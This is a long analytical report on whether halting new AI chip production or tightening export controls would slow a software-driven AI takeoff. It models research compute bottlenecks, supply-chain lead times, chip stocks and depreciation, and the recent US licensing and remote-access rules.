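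If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort and the condition for a takeoff becomes φ > 1. Better software would have to make the next improvement so much easier that human researchers could have started a takeoff on their own. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible. New chips are valuable when σ is below 1 because they raise the limit on research effort. Once labour is abundant, doubling experiment compute allows research to go twice as fast.

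A developer could also increase experiment compute by reassigning chips it already has. In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, experiments grow from 5% of a leading company's compute to 35%, which would be a sevenfold increase even without new chips. But if experiments already use most of the compute that isn't serving customers, there is much less to reassign. Taking the 30% that Dean assigns to customers in 2025 would then increase experiment compute by only about 40%. A severe shortage of experiment compute would therefore make new chips more important, and would also make developers more tempted to reassign the chips that serve customers.

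Ho and Whitfill consider the case between these two, with σ equal to 1. There is no ceiling, but a shortage can still prevent acceleration. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and stays fixed, only labour, with its one-third weight, benefits from better software, so a shortage would cut their central estimates of r by two-thirds, to between 0.4 and 0.6.

This penalty disappears if better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Whether those gains are enough depends on how much a developer can learn from small experiments.

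### Small tests and large models

The interviewees disagreed about whether research would run short of experiment compute. They said coding time is the usual constraint on small experiments, so automated researchers could run many more of them cheaply. Large experiments would gain less, since researchers have by then fixed most bugs at smaller scales. But some methods only work on large models. One researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a small test might have led a developer to drop it.

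*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar evidence that the algorithmic improvements most helpful at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues in which the efficiency of pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

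They give an extreme example of what this could mean on fixed chips. Suppose a new algorithm brings its full benefit only if the developer's training compute grows to match. Automated researchers could then invent a series of brilliant algorithms, and models would still stop improving until new chips arrived. This would be a shortage of training compute rather than experiment compute, but new chips would relieve both.

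Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had reason to look for methods that suit large runs. If no new chips were coming, researchers might look for different methods and find them. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, because nobody has had much reason to search for them.

### How much faster the researchers expected to go

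The interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine having 900 times as much labour, as in Forethought's simulation. The researchers thought overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run.

In the formula with equal weights, those answers correspond to values of ρ from about −1 to −0.07, which is nearly the whole range in dispute. They are too optimistic for a takeoff on fixed chips, because the scenario let compute keep growing at its recent rate. Forethought's simulation held compute constant and used a median speed-up of eight for the same 900-fold increase. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.25 and a maximum speed-up of 16, which is slightly more pessimistic than Davidson's own range, though part of the reduction accounts for duplicated work.

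Researchers expected anything from small to very large gains from better experimental design. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI workforce that picked more of those could gain a lot. Several saw more room for improvement in work that needs little compute. One said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning (further training a finished model for a particular purpose) more than a shortage of chips does.

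The sample was small and probably unrepresentative, since all five people came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and they answered in March 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers' later choices are at least as informative. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so it may still be modest. But OpenAI evidently thought that some of its research chips were more useful for running agents than for running experiments.

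### Research that has to happen in order

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a developer might not be able to use millions of researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that most takeoff models wrongly assume it could. Two teams that write the same paper produce one paper's worth of knowledge, so more researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

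Trammell identifies two obstacles. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each experiment. Second, the researchers have to coordinate. AI copies can share code and records instantly, which should bring a large one-off gain over human teams, but many copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have.

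Trammell calls the tools and methods that let more researchers work at once "parallelization technology". Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. What happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the usual models are right and r decides whether progress accelerates.
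- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off continued acceleration.

Nobody has estimated which case applies. An r above 1 is still necessary for a takeoff to keep accelerating on fixed inputs, but in Trammell's model it is no longer sufficient.

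Extra chips would do less to remove these obstacles than to relieve a chip shortage. Another million chips of the same speed would not shorten an experiment whose steps have to run in sequence. Faster chips might, so a restriction that kept them out could still matter even if a limit on the number of chips would not.

### Odds that leave experiments out

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before AI can do all the research. For progress to accelerate in that period, AI must improve fast enough in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed workforce of AI copies has to cover more and more tasks.

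Tadepalli estimates the returns to each, with 1 again as the threshold:

- Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.
- For capability he uses METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

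Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulation runs. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. He warns that 49% is not the probability of a takeoff, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and the data are poor.

The compute in this model only runs AI researchers. Tadepalli says it leaves out experiment compute, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His 49% figure therefore doesn't account for the sceptics' objection, and a shortage of experiments would lower it. The model also leaves out AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions, and including it could raise the figure.

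His work does show how much the result depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which is poorly measured. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty. A takeoff never happens in the 20% of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of runs in the fastest 20%. In one of his four sources, efficiency gains that don't depend on scale are only about 9% a year. If that figure were right for a world with fixed chips, the returns to efficiency would be about 0.1, and no plausible progress in capability could compensate.

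### Measurements that would separate the views

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. Agents can also multiply labour a hundredfold, which no company could do with human staff. With equal weights and fixed compute, a hundredfold increase in labour should raise the pace of research about fourfold if ρ is −0.4, sixfold if it is −0.2 and tenfold if it is zero. Differences of that size should be visible even in noisy results.

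Their easiest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would hardly distinguish between values of ρ, as the table of ceilings shows, but they would reveal the weights on researchers and compute. If managers expected far more from doubling compute than from doubling staff, compute would already be the scarcer input, and the ceilings would be lower than Davidson's. If they expected doubling both to make progress much less than twice as fast, duplicated work would be a likely reason.

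Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring progress over a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would mark the current limit to parallel research. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit moves.

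Developers could settle part of the argument by publishing records they presumably already have. Yearly figures for experiment compute would replace the constant ratio that undermines Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate. Data on the compute needed to run models at a fixed level of performance would narrow Tadepalli's range. Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. Few organisations could run these tests at full scale, because testing an algorithm at the frontier takes enough chips for a frontier training run.

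## What stopping new chips would change, and when

Even if automated research ran short of experiment compute, a halt to new chips would slow it only after the chips already on their way had reached data centres.

### From wafer to working chip

To make an AI chip, TSMC first prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of the finished chip. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Another company usually builds the chip into a server, and the data centre's operator installs and tests the server.

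Chip companies seldom disclose how long the wafer, memory and packaging each take, but buyers know how long they wait for an order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for tens of thousands of chips at about half a year. Part of that wait is time in a queue before work on the order starts. The table compares this wait with Epoch AI's figures for the slower stages and with the installation times discussed earlier.

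| Stage | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Expanding an existing factory | About 2 years |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years, up to 3 for the largest |
| Filling a large order (queue, wafers, memory, packaging, delivery) | About 6 months |
| Installing chips after their sale | A few weeks to 6 months |

Determined builders can beat some of these times. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though Epoch AI says a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Delivery of factory equipment is harder to speed up. Most of the equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine.

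At any moment, a large amount of computing capacity has been shipped but not yet installed. If every company had stopped shipping chips at the end of 2025, the installed base would still have grown by 25%, assuming installation takes one quarter, or by 67%, assuming it takes two. Half-finished chips at TSMC would have added more if the factories had been allowed to complete them.

Cutting off memory may be the quickest way to interrupt chip production. Epoch AI describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the shortage the worst in 25 years in the industry. Packaging plants are unlikely to hold large reserves when memory is that scarce. If the three memory makers stopped delivering, production of finished chips would probably stop within weeks, even if TSMC kept processing wafers.

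### Halting factories, production or installation

A government could "stop new chips" by banning the building of new factories, the making of chips or the switching on of new ones. The delay before a ban affected the number of chips running would range from years for a ban on new factories to almost nothing for a ban on switching chips on.

A ban on new and expanded factories would take about two years to affect wafer output, because projects under way would have to be exempt or already finished. Even then, existing factories would keep running at full output, and AI companies could outbid other buyers for their wafers. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production processes in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. Packaging and memory have much less slack. TSMC reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold between 2023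 and 2024, so banning further packaging expansion could slow the growth of chip output within a year or so.

A ban on making chips would start to limit the number of chips in use after about six months if factories could finish the wafers they had started. That allows three months for manufacturing and three for installation, which is probably a little short. If factories had to stop with wafers half-processed, the delay would be only the three months for installation.

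A ban on switching on new chips would work at once, but unused chips would pile up if factories kept producing them. If production were enough to grow the installed stock 3.3-fold in a year, warehouses would by then hold more than twice as much computing capacity as data centres. Anyone who broke the ban, or persuaded a government to lift it, could then expand as fast as they found buildings and electricity.

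### How much of the expected stock would be left

The effect of a production halt depends on how fast the stock would otherwise have grown. Let g be that annual growth factor, d the lag in years and T the time since the halt began.

1. Without a halt, the stock is g^T times its starting size after T years.
2. With a halt, it grows normally until time d and then stays at g^d times its starting size.
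3. From time d onwards, the fraction of the expected stock that remains is g^d ÷ g^T, or g^−(T − d). Before then it is 100%.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales and found that world capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. If capacity stopped growing six months after new chips were stopped, then after one year it would be 3.3^−0.5, or 55%, of what the trend would have produced. After two years it would be 3.3^−1.5, or 17%.

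| Type of halt | Lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | None | 74% | 55% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Production | 6 months | 100% | 100% | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| Production, if g is 2.5 | 6 months | 100% | 100% | 63% | 25% | 10% |
| New and expanded factories | 2 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

The last row needs a different calculation because existing factories keep producing at a constant rate. That calculation leaves out improvements in chip design, which would let the same number of wafers provide more computing power each year.

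A production halt would have no effect on a takeoff that lasted three or six months. But because the stock of installed chips doubles so quickly, new supply starts to matter well before the end of the first year, and after two years five-sixths of the expected capacity would be missing. Manheim's argument that chip policy is slow therefore holds for factories but is much weaker for a halt to production.

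These percentages compare the stock with what it would have been without the halt, but the halt does not shrink the existing stock. With a six-month lag, the installed base grows by 82% after the halt begins and then stays at that size. Two years after the halt began, it is only 17% of the expected stock.

A longer lag weakens the effect of the halt somewhat. With a nine-month lag, the stock is at 74% of its expected size after one year and 22% after two. The lag also varies from chip to chip, which affects when the shortage begins more than how deep it gets. Suppose half of all new capacity takes three months to arrive and the other half takes nine. The shortage then starts after three months, and the stock falls to 87% of its expected size at six months and 58% at one year, close to the 55% in the table.

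### Which growth rate to use

The 3.3-fold rate fits 2022 to 2025 but is probably too high for the end of 2026. It includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 and the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. Since 2024, additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its new Rubin chips, but none had appeared in its reported sales by the end of July.

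Growth could also slow for longer because larger clusters take more time to build. When developers needed only a few thousand chips, they could rent them within days. Now they need new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the time between planning and use. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implies. Investors would also want to see a return on one stage before paying for the next.

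Growth in the largest customers' spending on computing has not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But if the world's stock only doubled each year, a production halt would leave 35% of the expected total after two years instead of 17%, because the halt would prevent less growth.

In the April 2025 supply forecast behind AI 2027, Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to reach 18 million H100e by the end of that year, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as much chip area, which together give growth of about 2.25-fold a year. He thought packaging and memory would limit production, and that wafers would not become a limit until after 2027.

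Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for 2025 was close to the 20 million that companies had actually sold, partly because two errors cancelled out. He overestimated the stock at the end of 2024, putting it at 8.5 million, while Epoch AI's finding that it tripled during 2025 implies a starting point of less than 7 million. He then underestimated the new chips added in 2025, expecting about 11 million H100e when the actual figure was more than 13 million.

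Dean's figure for 2026 now looks too low. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the total sold would pass 50 million by the end of December. His spending forecast also looks low. He expected $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

He correctly predicted that memory would become scarce, but manufacturers still expanded faster than he expected. The stock would only need to slightly more than double in 2027 to reach his figure of 100 million.

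### Taking chips from other users

A halt to production would fix the world's total number of chips, but one developer could keep growing by taking a larger share of them. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. If it somehow obtained all the rest, it would have about 7 to 10 times as many chips. Its capacity has been growing fourfold a year, so that would be enough for roughly 1.4 to 1.7 years of growth at the same pace. The world's stock would also keep growing during the six-month lag, so in principle the halt might not slow OpenAI's growth for about two years.

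To do that, it would have to take chips from others far faster than it ever has, because most of its past growth came from the growth of the whole industry. If OpenAI's computing capacity grows fourfold in a year when the world's stock of chips triples, its share rises by only a third. Dean expected the leading company's share to rise by about half each year through 2027. Once the world's stock stopped growing, share gains of that size would increase a developer's capacity by 33% to 50% a year, instead of 300%.

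Its rivals would be trying to do the same. The five largest frontier developers already used between 38% and about half of running capacity at the end of 2025. If all five tried to keep quadrupling their computing capacity, they would take over all the chips everyone else was using in six to eight months. After that, any of them could grow only by taking chips from the other four.

Price is another obstacle. Renting the other 14 million H100e that were running at the end of 2025 would have cost OpenAI more than $200 billion a year at the $1.70 an hour it was then paying for each, and over $550 billion at the $4.50 that Google is paying SpaceX. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Doubling its 2025 holdings would have cost another $26 billion to $69 billion a year, which is expensive, but a company that thought a takeoff was under way could still afford it.

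Money might not be enough, because long-term cloud contracts already commit much of the remaining capacity, according to Epoch AI. A developer would have to wait for those contracts to end or pay the customers to give them up. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, but agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for them, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. SpaceX's own AI lab could do without those chips, but Google's and Meta's labs may not be able to spare theirs.

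Some of the chips would also be awkward to use. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different software from Nvidia's, and thousands of small clusters in different buildings can't easily work together on one large training run. That matters less for automated researchers, since each group of copies can run separately. A developer short of capacity could move its inference to rented chips and keep its best-connected clusters for training.

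A production halt would therefore first raise prices for startups, universities and companies with ordinary uses for AI, while the richest developers kept expanding. If a takeoff were already under way inside one of those developers, the halt might do little to slow it for a year or more, even though the world had far fewer chips than expected.

### Wear and obsolescence

Without replacements, the installed base would eventually shrink. Companies normally add capacity so much faster than old chips wear out that Epoch AI ignores depreciation when it estimates growth.

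Because of the same rapid growth, most chips would be young when a halt took effect. Suppose the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly four years. Only 3% of capacity would be gone one year after the last installation, 9% after two years and 30% after three. The remaining 70%, installed in the final year before deliveries ended, would fail during the fourth year. Real lifetimes vary, so the decline would be smoother. If chips lasted three years, each of these losses would come a year earlier, and if they lasted six, two years later.

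Wear adds little to the effect of the halt over the first two years. If chips last four years, wear lowers the stock remaining at two years from 17% to 16% of what was expected.

Owners would probably also keep their chips for longer. Companies often stop using a chip for frontier work while it still functions, because newer ones do more computation per dollar and per watt. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the last frontier model trained on each design appeared a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Older generations also become a smaller share of the total because so many new chips arrive. Epoch AI finds that they tend to make up less than half of Nvidia's cumulative capacity about four years after their introduction.

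A halt would end both kinds of obsolescence. The best chips on the day of the halt would remain the best, so it would become worth repairing them or taking parts from broken servers. Better software would also make each surviving chip more useful. If owners looked after their chips, a government would have to wait most of a decade for the installed base to wear out, and a software-driven takeoff is unlikely to take that long.

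### How much delay a halt would buy

A smaller stock of chips doesn't slow AI progress in proportion. The direct effect is easy to estimate using Forethought's assumption that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more computing power.

If software improves at six times its recent pace during a takeoff, a fixed stock of chips would allow three years' worth of progress in one year. With normal chip supply, growing capacity adds another half-year of progress per year, so the same three years' worth takes a little over ten months. A production halt that takes six months to affect capacity would lengthen this to 11 months, a delay of about three weeks.

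If the pace of software improvement only doubles, three years' worth of progress takes two years with normal chip supply and two years and nine months with the halt.

Both estimates are minimums, because they assume software would improve just as fast without new chips. If research depends heavily on experiments, the halt would slow software progress too, and the delay could be several times longer.

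METR's time horizons grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes an extreme form of that dependence, in which algorithms improve because developers invest in more computing, so the growth of time horizons depends on the growth of compute. In this model, if OpenAI's computing grew only as fast as the company projected, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the 2019–2025 trend continued.

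The model assumes that software can't speed up on its own, which rules out a software-driven takeoff. Under that assumption, it estimates that even a slowdown would cause a seven-year delay, and a full halt would presumably cause a longer one. These results can't help decide whether a halt would stop a software-driven takeoff.

Informal guesses at the delay are mostly much shorter. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, considers a 95% cut in chip production for a few years. It suggests this might gain "a few months or a year", but also that it might not. Such a cut is almost a complete halt, since the remaining production would add only about 5% or 6% to the stock each year. One reply objected that the plan would require Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that didn't comply would profit enormously.

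Other participants in online discussions expect a larger effect. One guessed that a worldwide stop to chip production would make the wait for vastly superhuman AI 1.3 to 3 times as long, adding a few years at most. Another ran a forecasting model and found that the delay depended heavily on when computing power stopped growing. If growth stopped at the start of 2027, AI able to automate coding arrived in 2039 instead of 2030. If it stopped at the start of 2029, the same AI arrived in 2031, about a year late.

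That run was an unpublished experiment with uncertain inputs, but the halt formula shows why the date matters. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, stopping new chips at the start of 2027 would leave only 16% of the stock expected without a halt by the start of 2029. Stopping at the start of 2029 would leave the full stock, with automation about a year away.

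## What export controls can reach in time

A worldwide halt to production would hold back every developer at once, but no government has imposed one. The existing controls are mostly American rules on what companies may sell to China and a few other countries. They change who gets the chips more than how many there are. While chips are scarce, a processor that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba goes to another buyer, quite possibly an American cloud company. Since January 2026, American licensing rules have required companies that want to sell advanced chips to China to show that the sale won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

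Export controls therefore don't restrict the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and they may make its next purchases slightly easier. They can't stop a takeoff inside an American developer, but they can affect how far behind its foreign rivals are when the takeoff starts. A developer with a two-year lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken than one with a two-month lead.

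### Delays for chips, memory and machines

Erich Grunewald, who researches chip controls, argued that some export controls take effect much sooner than others, in reply to Manheim's 2025 argument that chip policy acts too slowly to matter. He estimated that a buyer needs 6 to 12 months to purchase and install chips, then another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A restriction on chip sales in 2025 could therefore start to affect Chinese models in 2027. New controls on chipmaking equipment would start to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect models a year or two later, around 2030.

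Automated researchers shorten the first of these delays. A developer can use new chips to run more copies of a model it already has, without training a new one, so blocking those chips would set it back from the day they would have been switched on.

| What the rule restricts | Whom it binds | Delay before capacity falls below what it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Chinese buyers and their suppliers | 6–12 months |
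| High-bandwidth memory and chip-design software | Chinese chip companies | Longer than for chips, shorter than for equipment |
| Chipmaking equipment | Chinese chip factories | About 3–4 years |
| Remote access to chips abroad | Chinese customers of foreign data centres | About 3 months for existing services |

The first three rows follow Grunewald, and the last reflects a deadline in a November 2026 rule.

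The estimate for equipment has a precedent in the ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading chips. Only ASML makes these machines, and China has been unable to buy them since 2019. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to use older ASML machines and expose the same layer several times, which slows production and spoils more chips. Grunewald thought this handicap was apparent by 2023, four years after the ban. He expected China to go without EUV machines for at least another five years, and plausibly well into the 2030s. An equipment ban could therefore take effect far too late for a takeoff next year but still leave China with fewer chips for one in 2035.

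Manheim accepted these dates but thought the second supported his own case. Some forecasters Grunewald cited expected AI to outperform human programmers by about 2029. If they are right, an equipment control that starts to work in 2030 is irrelevant. That seems correct for new equipment controls, though not for the 2019 ban, which has had time to work.

In another reply, a specialist in chip export policy objected to Manheim's division of the future into short and long timelines. The specialist thought China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so controls could matter a great deal for any takeoff in the decade before then. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the computing capacity could run ten times as many AI agents.

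Manheim doubted that controls could preserve such an advantage. He compared an export ban to a tax that makes chips more expensive in China but doesn't stop smugglers and middlemen from supplying them as long as the profit is high enough. The specialist answered that controls can work even if some chips get through. Sanctions didn't stop Russia from selling oil, but they forced it to accept $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price, and chips are easier to control because so few companies make them.

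### DeepSeek's old chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company keeping the chips it had before export controls began. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in October 2022, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, already had about 10,000 A100s. Measured by peak 8-bit performance, they were equivalent to roughly 3,200 H100e.

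Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links between chips, which kept it within the rules. The Commerce Department banned its export to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek already had H800s. It reported using 2,048 of them to train V3, the model on which it built its reasoning model R1. The training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the ban.

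To prevent that training run, a government would have had to take away chips that DeepSeek already owned, or ban the H800 before DeepSeek bought it. Chips last three to six years, so those bought in mid-2023 could work until 2029.

The October 2023 ban had barely had time to work when DeepSeek succeeded, because by Grunewald's estimate a restriction takes one to two and a half years to affect models. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that the controls had failed, though many commentators took it as proof. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips was also small. OpenAI was using roughly 400,000 to 500,000 H100e at the end of 2024, around 200 times as many. At 7 to 13 H100e per agent, the estimate from today's running costs, DeepSeek's cluster could run only about 160 to 290 agents, so a stockpile large enough to train one impressive model may be far too small for a takeoff.

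A fixed stock of chips loses most of its share of the world's computing capacity within a year as everyone else adds chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has called chip restrictions the company's main problem. According to the chip-policy specialist who replied to Manheim, DeepSeek spent much of 2025 trying and failing to train a model on Huawei's chips.

### Today's stock is yesterday's supply

DeepSeek could train on its H800s in 2024 because Nvidia had been allowed to sell them in 2023. The same reasoning applies to whole countries. Early export controls help determine how many chips each side has when a takeoff starts, and this is the main reply to the argument that installed chips matter more than new supply.

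Export controls don't have to start long before a takeoff to affect the chips it runs on. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is new, so a takeoff that began this month would run mainly on chips delivered since late 2024. American controls were in force for that whole period.

The distribution of chips is consistent with this reply. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of capacity has gone to the United States and 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Applied to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, those shares are 14.4 million and 2 million. China therefore had only slightly more computing capacity than OpenAI alone was using. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take a little over two years to reach the American total for 2025.

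American companies spend far more on data centres and would probably lead without any controls, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that controls caused the gap. Chinese companies' attempted purchases are better evidence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) discloses applications to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Most of the applications were for Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100e, or AMD's roughly comparable MI325X, so the total request was about 1.7 times China's stock at the end of 2025. Buyers who expect to get only part of an order may ask for more than they need, but even half the requested chips would have nearly doubled China's capacity.

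Smuggling is the main counterevidence. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought 660,000 H100e into China, about a third of the country's computing capacity. That is as much as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

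If smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, that implies a stock of about 2 million H100e, which matches the figure from Epoch AI's regional shares. Without the smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.3 million, and the American advantage would have been nearly 11 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. Smuggling has therefore weakened the controls considerably but has not made them useless. Manheim's comparison of the controls to a tax fits these numbers fairly well, but controls that keep China's stock several times smaller than the American one still matter if a takeoff starts before China can catch up.

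### What a seven-to-one advantage is worth

National totals overstate the gap in one respect and understate it in another, because a takeoff would probably begin inside a single developer. If China's largest developer used a fifth of the country's chips, it would have had about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's holdings. The estimate based on today's running costs implies that 6% of those chips could run about 1,800 to 3,400 agents, while the same share of OpenAI's chips could run 8,000 to 16,000.

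A government could narrow that gap quickly by pooling its companies' chips. If China had given all 2 million of its H100e to one project, that project would have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI had at the time. But OpenAI is likely to have 5.5 to 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. Export controls can't prevent a government from pooling chips, but they do limit what the pooled project could achieve.

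More researchers would speed up the leader's software progress, but by less than its lead in chips. Under the median assumption in Forethought's simulation, seven times as many researchers would make software progress about 1.8 times as fast (7^0.3) if experiment compute stayed fixed. A side with seven times as many chips could also run seven times as many experiments, so its speed advantage would be larger, and could be close to sevenfold if research depends heavily on experiments.

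The leader could lose much of that advantage if rivals copied its software. A takeoff produces algorithms and trained models, and a thief can copy those far faster than anyone can build a data centre. Chip controls don't prevent the theft, but they limit how many copies of a stolen model the thief can run.

Rented chips also make the 7-to-1 ratio misleading, since Epoch AI's regional shares show where chips are, not who uses them. About 18% of capacity, or 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, was in neither the United States nor China. If Chinese companies had rented a quarter of it, they would have had 2.9 million H100e in total, and the American advantage would have been about 5 to 1. Singapore's Megaspeed is one company that sells this kind of remote access, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

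### The November rule on remote access

Until recently, American rules dealt mainly with where a chip went, so a Chinese company could often rent chips overseas that it couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule against this in November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

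The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e, or about four racks of GB200 chips.

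That limit is low for AI research, enough to run only 60 to 110 agents today. Chinese customers would need about 137 separate data centres, each just under the limit, to assemble the 104,000 H100e in the OpenAI example. Facilities count together if their operator links them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Automated researchers can work in separate groups, so customers could conceivably evade the limit by spreading them out, but they would need many cooperative or careless suppliers.

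The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Operators that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. An operator that defies the rule could keep running its current chips, at least for a while, but would risk losing access to new ones. The threat works best against a company that expects to need several more generations of chips. A customer that believed a takeoff would be over within months might offer enough money to persuade an operator to take the risk.

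American developers are largely exempt even when they build abroad. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users headquartered in the US, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. OpenAI or Google could therefore expand in Malaysia on terms unavailable to a Malaysian cloud company.

The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The repeal removes the export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government has tightened control over rented hardware while dropping a rule on the software that a takeoff would improve.

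### Licences for 879,868 chips

Shortly before the November rule, the government had been loosening its controls on finished chips. The January 2026 licensing change ended its effective presumption against approving applications for chips such as the H200. PBS News reports that by 11 May the agency had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the number requested.

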